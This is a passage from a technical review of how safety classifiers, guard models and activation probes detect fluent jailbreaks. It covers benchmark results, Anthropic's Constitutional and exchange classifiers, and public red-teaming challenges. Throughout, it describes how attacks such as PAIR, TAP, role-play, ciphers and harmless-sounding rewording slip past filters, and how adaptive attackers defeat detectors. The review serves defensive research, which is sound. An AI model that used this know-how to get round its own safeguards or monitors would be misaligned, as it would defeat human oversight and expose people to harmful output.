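Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers could design suffixes that cause smaller shifts in entropy, but none of the suffixes in their test targeted CPD Online. Chen and colleagues did test FJD against an attacker with full access to both Vicuna-7B and the detector, and FJD's AUROC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. Suffixes optimised in the same way on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then used on Vicuna were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89.

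## Do classifiers that judge meaning catch fluent attacks?

Classifiers that judge meaning catch most fluent attacks in published tests, far more than perplexity or keyword filters do. They do much worse on framings unlike their training examples, and the most sensitive classifiers flag many harmless prompts. The strongest systems judge the answer together with the prompt. Attackers have broken some of these too, but only after a lot of work.

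### How a guard model works

A guard model is usually an ordinary language model that its developer has fine-tuned to predict safety labels. The training data are prompts and answers labelled according to the developer's list of prohibited categories, such as violence or fraud. To check a new text, the operator inserts it into a template that describes the task and reads the probability that the model assigns to the label "unsafe". The system blocks the text if that probability exceeds a threshold.

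The label depends on what a text asks for, so the classifier can learn that two very different wordings both request the lemonade recipe. But it learns this from examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar wording for the same reason a chat model's refusals can.

Guard models vary a lot in size and scope. Among those that *AprielGuard* (2025) describes, Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also handles images, while Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million and detects only jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it decides and has no default policy, so the operator writes the rules into its prompt.

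An operator can run a guard model on the prompt, the answer or both. Checking the answer is most useful when the prompt hides its aim. The request for a novel chapter about a lemonade stall contains no recipe, but the chapter will contain one if the jailbreak works.

### Six filters against readable attacks

The broadest comparison of these classifiers is *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, whose final version appeared in July 2026. Xin, Chen and colleagues took 417 harmful requests from five existing benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran nine attacks on five open models and most of the same attacks on two GPT-4 models, then applied six filters:

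- **OpenAI's moderation API** is a hosted classifier for categories such as violence and self-harm.
- **Llama Guard** is Meta's general guard model. The study describes the first version, from 2023, but links to the third.
- **Prompt Guard** is a small Meta classifier that sorts prompts into harmless ones, injections and jailbreaks.
- **InjecGuard** is a similar classifier whose training discourages it from reacting to single trigger words.
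- **GradSafe** pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how training on that pair would change certain parameters of a model. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar changes.
- **o3** is a general reasoning model from OpenAI. Xin and colleagues asked it whether each text described harmful behaviour.

Three of the nine attacks matter most here because they produce readable text. AdvPrompter adds a fluent suffix to the request, PAIR rewrites the request, and TAP works like PAIR but tries several rewrites at once. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged. The attack prompts targeted Qwen2.5-7B.

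| Filter | Plain harmful requests | AdvPrompter | TAP | PAIR | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77 | 69 | 71 | 61 | 5 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 92 | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Prompt Guard | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 12 |
| o3 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 14 |

Llama Guard's recall is only 4 percentage points lower on AdvPrompter than on plain requests, probably because a fluent suffix leaves the harmful request intact. The drop is 19 points for PAIR, which rewords the request. o3's recall barely fell on any of the three attacks. Xin and colleagues suggest that its reasoning helps, but o3 is also a far more capable model than the other filters, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

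Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its recall isn't evidence that it can recognise an attack. The set-up may partly explain the false alarms. Xin and colleagues added the probabilities for "injection" and "jailbreak" and flagged a prompt if the sum reached 0.99. The injection category is meant largely for text from third parties, such as web pages, where any instruction is suspicious, but an ordinary user's message is usually an instruction too.

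This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. With Prompt Guard among the six, at least one filter would flag nearly every prompt in any set, harmful or not. The results for o3 support the conclusion better, but o3 flagged 14 per cent of the harmless requests. It also took about 7 seconds and cost about one US cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

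The false-positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The exact figures are also uncertain, because a chart in the same study implies rates of 10 per cent for Llama Guard and 2 per cent for GradSafe, instead of 6 and 12.

GradSafe is particularly weak against attacks that use fiction. It flagged only 15 per cent of prompts from DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside nested fictional scenes, while Llama Guard flagged 88 per cent. Xin and colleagues attribute GradSafe's failures to its reliance on prompts to which "Sure" is a natural reply.

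### What does checking the answer add?

Five of the six filters can also check answers. The next table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that each of these five flagged. The first row shows how many answers GPT-4 judged to be successful jailbreaks.

| | AdvPrompter | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, according to GPT-4 | 40 | 98 | 68 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 27 | 38 | 32 |
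| Llama Guard | 44 | 80 | 61 |
| Prompt Guard | 15 | 16 | 55 |
| InjecGuard | 29 | 31 | 27 |
| o3 | 68 | 96 | 92 |

Many of these answers were refusals, which contain nothing to detect, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that a filter failed. For TAP, though, almost every answer was harmful, and OpenAI's filter flagged only 38 per cent. For AdvPrompter and PAIR, o3 flagged more answers than the judge counted as successful. It may have caught partly harmful answers that the judge did not count, or raised false alarms.

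Checking the answer as well as the prompt modestly improved detection of these three attacks. With Llama Guard, the share of attempts that escaped detection fell from 23 to 16 per cent for PAIR and from 17 to 9 per cent for TAP. It fell only from 8 to 7 per cent for AdvPrompter, whose prompts already revealed the request.

Checking the answers too helped more against ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites the request and places it inside another task, such as filling in a table. On Llama-3.1-8B, OpenAI's filter missed 58 per cent of ReNeLLM attempts when it checked only the prompts, and 39 per cent when it also checked the answers. ReNeLLM sometimes misspells or partly translates the request, so not all its prompts are fluent. The result still fits the idea that an answer reveals more when the prompt hides its aim.

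Some other cells in the study's tables can't be right. Prompt Guard is listed as flagging 99 per cent of PAIR prompts on GPT-4o but letting 29 per cent of the attempts through. For AutoDAN prompts aimed at Mistral-7B, o3's detection rate is 23 per cent in the table but 99 per cent in a chart of the same test. The Qwen2.5-7B figures above agree with each other to within two percentage points, but elsewhere in the tables a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one filter is better than another.

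The target models are also old. *aiXamine* (2026) scores newer chat models from 0 to 100 on resistance to jailbreaks. Against PAIR, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99, Claude 4.5 96, GPT-5 75 and Gemini 3 20. A filter matters much more for a model that often answers such prompts than for one that nearly always refuses them.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Most prompts in these tests come from public collections or well-known attack programs, and guard models may have trained on similar text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Of the new prompts, 47 presented a harmful request as research and 28 as a business matter, both typical of fluent jailbreaks.

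The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 percentage points.

The two groups of prompts are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a classifier can get harmless prompts right by flagging very little. But this explains only a small part of the gap. Even if Qwen3Guard passed every harmless public prompt, it must have caught about 85 per cent of the harmful ones. The same calculation shows that it caught between 29 and 36 per cent of the new harmful prompts.

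Young suggests that the models had seen the public prompts, or text like them, in training. That is plausible, but the new prompts may also be harder to recognise. A harmful request framed as a research question is harder to spot than a common role-play prompt, even for a model that has seen neither. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts written in the old styles.

Two of the guard models, including the Granite model with the smallest gap, sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. A guard model built from a chat model can evidently still answer prompts, so its operator should make sure its output never reaches the user.

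### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

Even a good classifier has low precision when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

correct alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 per cent, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 90 ÷ 99,900, or about 0.09 per cent. At the 6 per cent rate that Xin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, there would be about 6,000 false alarms.

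If a second filter with the same error rates and independent mistakes checked the 1,089 flagged prompts, 81 correct alarms and about 10 false ones would remain. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be correct, but the system would catch only 81 of the 100 harmful prompts. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

A service with many users therefore needs a false-positive rate far lower than most research papers report, or a milder response than blocking when the classifier flags something.

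### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of classifiers built for a large service. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they generate the training data:

1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain language of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
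2. A language model without safety training writes prompts for each category, and answers to them.
3. Other models translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers fine-tune one classifier on prompts and another on answers, adding many ordinary harmless texts to limit false alarms.

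The third step is the most relevant to fluent jailbreaks, because it gives the classifier many wordings of the same request with the same label. Adding more kinds of rewriting, using a larger classifier, and training on more data each generally improved recall at a fixed false-positive rate. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the constitution and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

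After each token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 people actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a **universal jailbreak**, a single strategy that gets a model to give detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Each participant had the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

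None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so this result shows little about a system people could use.

The best partial attacks mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or produced very long answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that these attacks exploited the automated grading more than any weakness in the classifiers, because many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. That is plausible for the long answers. But many fluent jailbreaks also reword questions to sound harmless, and this did get past the classifiers. It is uncertain how much useful information the rewording obtained.

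On a random tenth of the prompts from this exercise, the attack success rate was 14 per cent with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent.

A later version was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests with questions about chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

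Anthropic then opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. The last two can read as ordinary language.

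### Judging the answer together with the prompt

When separate classifiers check the prompt and the answer, the answer classifier can miss harmful content, because an answer may look harmless without the prompt. For example, if a prompt has established that "paint" stands for lemonade, a lemonade recipe reads like advice on mixing paint. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is writing the answer.

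They then reduced the computation the system needed, first by putting a small classifier in front of a larger one and then by replacing the small one with the activation probe described in the first section. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

In paid red-teaming, an attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

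| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing power. According to Anthropic, it would add about 1 per cent to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

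The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were just as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would reveal one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

Most of the drop in refusals came before the exchange classifier was introduced. The original paper reported 0.38 per cent, but the version of the old design used in this comparison already flagged only 0.073 per cent of traffic.

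Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is strong evidence that the system resists casual attackers, but it may not stop determined experts. Paid participants also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

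Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the output. The model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with the other. These attacks are far more elaborate than a plain rewording, which would probably reduce accuracy less.

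All these results concern weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic's constitution for these classifiers doesn't cover most other harmful requests, so only the model's safety training and any other filters could stop a fluent jailbreak that asks for help with fraud, for example.

### An outside test of current systems

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four commercial models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 67 building blocks from published and informal sources, including role-play, fictional documents, claims of authority and encodings. They made 1,000 random combinations of these and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

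| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three quarters of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none were for the two strongest models. Attackers who can choose between models would presumably choose the weaker ones.

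None of the 1,000 random attempts succeeded, but up to about 0.3 per cent of combinations could still work, and the building blocks allow more than 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers, such as PAIR and TAP.

The test measured each service as a whole, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers rather than better safety training. The combinations also mix fluent text with encodings. Still, many of their components are readable framings, and the results show that a developer can make a commercial model resistant to a large collection of them. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers screen prompts, written reasoning and answers separately, so that one check can catch what another misses.

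### Attackers who adapt to the classifier

In a small test, Xin and colleagues used TAP to attack Mistral-7B, with OpenAI's moderation API as the filter. TAP succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time without the filter and 28.4 per cent with it. When they adapted TAP to the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3 per cent.

They conclude that filters make attacks meaningfully harder. But in this test, the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which is little extra work for tripling the success rate. The result does support a weaker version of their claim, since attackers who don't adapt lose most of their success.

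*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the 12 defences were trained detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful or openly try to override the user's instructions. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors could not have flagged such text without many more false alarms. Perplexity filters have the same problem with fluent jailbreaks, but here the attacks resemble harmless text in meaning as well as wording.

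These figures do not carry over directly to the best current systems. The detector tests used prompt injections instead of jailbreaks, and at least three of the detectors were small classifiers that judged text without seeing a model's answer. The attackers also had a lot of computing power and could see how confident the detector was, which ordinary users of a chat service can't see. Still, given the study's results, a high detection rate on old prompts is very weak evidence of security. People in a competition with more than 500 participants also found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors.

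### Can layers and monitoring make up for this?

Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and concluded that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem. But they call detectors a useful, if limited, part of a defence because detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic responded to the successful attacks in its public challenge by arguing that a real service has advantages the test lacked. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered alarms and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

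These positions are compatible. As with Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter, making jailbreaks harder to find won't stop a patient attacker but still helps against casual ones. It matters whether finding a jailbreak costs $58 or takes an expert weeks, even if the system isn't secure in either case.

Monitoring accounts over time also reduces false alarms. Suppose again that a filter has 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Someone who sends 20 harmful prompts will trigger about 18 alarms. A harmless user who sends 100 prompts will trigger one on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million if the false alarms are independent. An operator can therefore learn much more from an account's history than from any single prompt. False alarms are not independent for people such as chemists and security researchers, whose legitimate work may trigger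 the filter every day, so a person would still need to review these accounts.

An attacker can make monitoring harder by using many accounts or by developing the prompt on another model. Monitoring is least useful against someone who starts with a fluent prompt that already works, because the classifier doesn't flag the prompt and the account looks like any other.

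## Do a model's internal activations give a fluent attack away?

Detectors that read a model's activations catch many fluent attacks that perplexity filters miss. But they often respond to an attack's style as well as its aim, so they do worse on attacks in unfamiliar styles and flag harmless prompts written like familiar attacks.

### What a probe measures

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). Each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and passes it on. The update also draws on earlier tokens, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole prompt.

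A **probe** is a small classifier trained on these activations. Researchers run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, save the activations at one layer and fit a weight for each number. The model itself doesn't change. *NeuroBreak* (2025) gives the usual formula for a linear probe:

probability of harm = sigmoid(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *h* is the activations, *w* is the weights and *b* is a constant. The function sigmoid(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* were −1, the sum would be (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5 and the probability would be 82 per cent.

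In *NeuroBreak*, probes trained on 3,600 prompts were 76 per cent accurate in the shallow layers and up to 93 per cent accurate in later ones. A probe adds very little computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

### Can ordinary wording hide the request from the model?

The case for probes depends on the hypothesis that a request will still show up in a model's activations, however ordinary an attacker makes the wording. To put a lemonade recipe in a novel chapter, a model must at some point compute that the chapter should include one. But that might not happen until it is writing the answer, which would be too late for a probe that reads only the activations from the prompt.

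*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) proposes that a concealed aim shows more strongly in deeper layers, as the model combines the words into a meaning. In a check on 500 prompts, the average harm reading rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. These averages cover a mixed collection of prompts, so they don't show whether well-disguised requests follow the same pattern.

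Earlier evidence only partly supports the hypothesis. The harm signal, which is separate from refusal, stayed high for the persona prompt that Chua and colleagues tested, but it fell for PAIR's rewrites and for Karne's softer wording.

### Separating the goal from the framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text* (February 2026), Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues studied attacks that keep a harmful goal but change how the prompt presents it. They tried to detect the change in presentation rather than the harmful goal.

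They start from research on framing in psychology, which found that people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In their account, a model weighs several considerations about a task, and the framing sets the weights:

comply if *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … > threshold

Suppose a task has a value of +3 for usefulness and −4 for harm, and the model complies if the weighted sum is above 0. With both weights at 1, the sum is −1 and the model refuses. If a framing raises the weight on usefulness to 1.5 and lowers the weight on harm to 0.5, the sum becomes 2.5 and the model complies with the same task. This example is a way of thinking about the attacks, and Farzam and colleagues did not measure such weights in a real model.

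To separate the two factors, they built a dataset of paired prompts that share either a goal or a framing. For example, requests for a novel chapter and a history lecture that both call for the lemonade recipe share a goal, and two requests for a novel chapter, one involving lemonade and the other soup, share a framing. GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten variations of each kind for every starting prompt. The harmful starting prompts came from the research on PAIR and the harmless ones from public safety benchmarks. Including the bare requests, the dataset has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

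The researchers then trained a small network, ReDAct, on the activations of one layer. It converts them into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The main parts of its training loss are

loss = contrast + 0.5 × overlap + reconstruction error

The contrast term rewards the network for giving similar goal lists to prompts with the same goal and dissimilar lists to the rest, and it treats framing in the same way. With one matching prompt and one non-matching prompt, it is

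contrast = −log[ e^(*s*/0.1) ÷ (e^(*s*/0.1) + e^(*d*/0.1)) ]

where *s* is the similarity to the matching prompt and *d* the similarity to the other. If *s* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, the term is almost zero. If the two values are swapped, it is about 8. The overlap term penalises goal and framing lists that point the same way, and the reconstruction error keeps the two lists from losing what was in the original activations.

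The separation was only partial. On Llama-3-8B, a prompt's goal explained 37 per cent of the variation in the goal lists. In the framing lists, the framing explained 22 per cent of the variation and the goal explained 18 per cent. Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap on purpose, because not every goal fits every framing. But the framing lists reflect the goal almost as much as the framing, so they are a weak basis for saying that a detector responds to framing alone.

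### How well did the framing detector work?

The detector, FrameShield, learns how the framing lists of about 1,200 harmless prompts vary. It rescales the lists so that every direction has the same spread, then sets aside the main directions, which account for 80 per cent of the original variation. It scores a new prompt by its distance from the average in the remaining directions and flags scores above the 95th percentile. One version uses the model's last layer. The other uses the layer in the second half of the network that best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones.

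The main comparison was with JBShield, which looks for activation patterns associated with toxic content and jailbreaks. The accuracies on the paired dataset were:

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 58% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 79% | 76% |
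| Qwen2-0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 89% |

The chosen-layer version was more accurate than JBShield on every model, by 1 to 28 percentage points. But accuracy alone doesn't show how many harmless prompts a detector flags. On Llama-2-7B, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 58 per cent and an F1 of 0.70. If half the prompts were harmful, these figures imply that it flagged about four fifths of the harmless ones, even though its threshold was meant to pass 95 per cent of them.

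A second comparison used the original PAIR prompts. On Llama-3-8B, FrameShield's last-layer version was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 77 per cent for JBShield, 60 for Llama Guard, 37 for GradSafe and 16 for SelfEx, which has a model examine its own answer. These figures appear to come from different mixes of prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy and F1 fit a test containing only attacks, while FrameShield's imply that attacks made up less than a fifth of its test. In that case, a detector that flagged nothing would have been right more than 80 per cent of the time on FrameShield's test.

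A detector that responded only to framing would also give the same score to a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same framing. Farzam and colleagues made many of their harmless prompts by putting a harmless goal into a harmful prompt's framing, so FrameShield's better results must come partly from something else. It may use goal information left in the framing lists, or small differences that GPT-4.1 introduced when it rewrote the prompts. Separate results for pairs with the same framing would help to distinguish these two explanations.

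The test on unseen data raises the same doubt. The researchers held out whole categories of goals, such as fraud, which should make no difference to a detector that ignores goals. The chosen-layer version's accuracy fell from 94 to 65 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81 to 59 per cent on Vicuna-13B, though it rose on three other models. The researchers did not hold out any type of attack. Nearly all the harmful framings came from PAIR or were GPT-4.1's imitations of PAIR's, so we can infer little from the results about other attacks, such as requests written in verse.

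### Skipping the layers that react to an attack

The other February study, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), used activations to detect jailbreaks and to interfere with them. It covered eight models: three base models, three versions trained to follow instructions, a Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The researchers recorded the output of every layer and of each layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens.

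For each layer, the recordings form a block of numbers with three dimensions: prompts, token positions and activations. The researchers approximated the block as a sum of 20 patterns:

value for prompt *i*, position *j*, activation *k* ≈ *a*₁(*i*)*b*₁(*j*)*c*₁(*k*) + … + *a*₂₀(*i*)*b*₂₀(*j*)*c*₂₀(*k*)

The 20 values of *a*(*i*) summarise prompt *i* at that layer, and a small classifier uses them to label the prompt. Its F1 was high on all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers.

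To interfere with an attack, the system estimates the probability of a jailbreak at every layer and skips any layer where it exceeds 0.7. Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on the Llama model without refusals, so that the model's own safety training could not explain the results. They used 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts.

| Part skipped | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts answered normally |
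|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 78 | 94 |
| Attention component only | 61 | 92 |

The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the answer was harmless, cut short, repetitive or incoherent. That is reasonable for a safety measure, but a user whose harmless prompt triggers the measure gets a broken answer instead of a refusal. The researchers give no success rate for the same prompts without skipping layers, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. They also did not compare skipping layers with blocking the prompts the classifier flags, which would be easier to build.

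The attacks were mainly personas, role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and none came from PAIR or GCG. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, so the test did not involve a new style. Most of the 22 attacks that still worked were personas or role-plays that repeated their instructions throughout the prompt.

Kadali and Papalexakis interpret the early separation as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it starts processing the prompt. Style seems a more likely explanation, since a long prompt that assigns a persona is worded differently from an ordinary question whether or not it asks for something harmful. Early layers mostly reflect wording, and even GPT-J, a base model with no safety training, showed the separation.

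Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found direct evidence that a probe's depth affects how well it detects harmful prompts. On Vicuna-7B, a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for a probe at layer 8. The layer-8 probe scored higher, at 0.87, when separating two collections of *harmless* prompts, so it had largely learned to recognize the kind of text.

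### Do probes learn intent or style?

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on models' internal activations to separate ordinary instructions from one set of harmful questions. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but caught only 0 to 43 per cent of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful sets. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent on the familiar sources, so high accuracy there can come from wording alone.

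They then made harmful requests harmless without changing the sentence pattern, for instance by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests to remove the pattern, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

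Those probes were trained on a single set of harmful questions, which makes shortcuts easy to learn, and the requests were blunt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on a much broader mix of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across the four main models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Another classifier using the same activations correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89 per cent of the time, so a probe could easily learn to recognise the source instead of the attack. Seven standard remedies did not close the gap.

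The held-out probe still caught 59.5 per cent of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent, while Llama Guard caught 28.9 per cent with a false-positive rate of 3.0 per cent. Llama Guard did far better on plain harmful requests, catching 97 per cent compared with the probe's 65 per cent, so the two could complement each other.

Activations do seem to carry information about a prompt's goal, even if a probe doesn't use it by default. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with prompt injections against AI agents. A detector based on one activation direction flagged 98 per cent of harmless instructions that had the same wrapper as an attack. When the researchers kept the wrapper fixed and varied only the goal, the activations separated harmful from harmless goals almost perfectly, even for goals not used in training.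 The separation was weaker, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the harmless goals involved actions similar to the harmful ones. Although the test used injections rather than jailbreaks, it suggests that developers should train probes on harmless prompts with the same framing as the attacks. Farzam and colleagues' paired data would suit this well, especially for a detector that uses the goal list.

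The most useful test on unseen attacks is also the most recent. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, with none of the tested attacks among them. They then tried it on twelve families of jailbreak, including PAIR, TAP and persuasive rewrites. They set the thresholds on real users' prompts, to flag about 5 or 1 per cent of harmless ones. The table gives averages over the twelve families:

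| Model | Probe, AUROC | Probe, attacks caught at 5% | Probe, attacks caught at 1% | Windowed perplexity, attacks caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.95 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 50.6% | 28.6% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.89 | 40.3% | 18.8% | 12.1% |

The probe caught two to three times as many attacks as windowed perplexity at the 5 per cent setting. At 1 per cent, it missed more than half the attacks on every model, despite its high AUROC. A threshold set on curated instructions to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts flagged 12 to 20 per cent of prompts from real users.

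Detection also varied between kinds of fluent attack. Tehabsim and colleagues report results by attack family for another internal detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. At the 5 per cent setting, it caught 73 to 91 per cent of PAIR prompts, depending on the model, but only 24 to 41 per cent of persuasive rewrites produced by Llama 2. The second range is rough because there were only 37 of those rewrites.

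The researchers then tested whether changing MTK's reference prompts affected which attacks it caught. On Llama-3-8B, it caught 0.2 per cent of prompts from one attack that adds a fixed template and a suffix. After they replaced 200 of the reference prompts with examples in that style, it caught all of them, but its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On Mistral-7B, a similar change cut that average from 47 to under 10 per cent and didn't help MTK catch the target attack. Adding examples of each new attack is therefore not a dependable way to keep such a detector up to date.

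Attackers who know about a probe can often find fluent prompts that it misses, as Alotaibi and Ahmed showed with an automated search.

### Who can use these detectors?

Anyone who runs the model can attach a probe to it, as Anthropic does in its deployed classifiers, but a customer of a closed model cannot.

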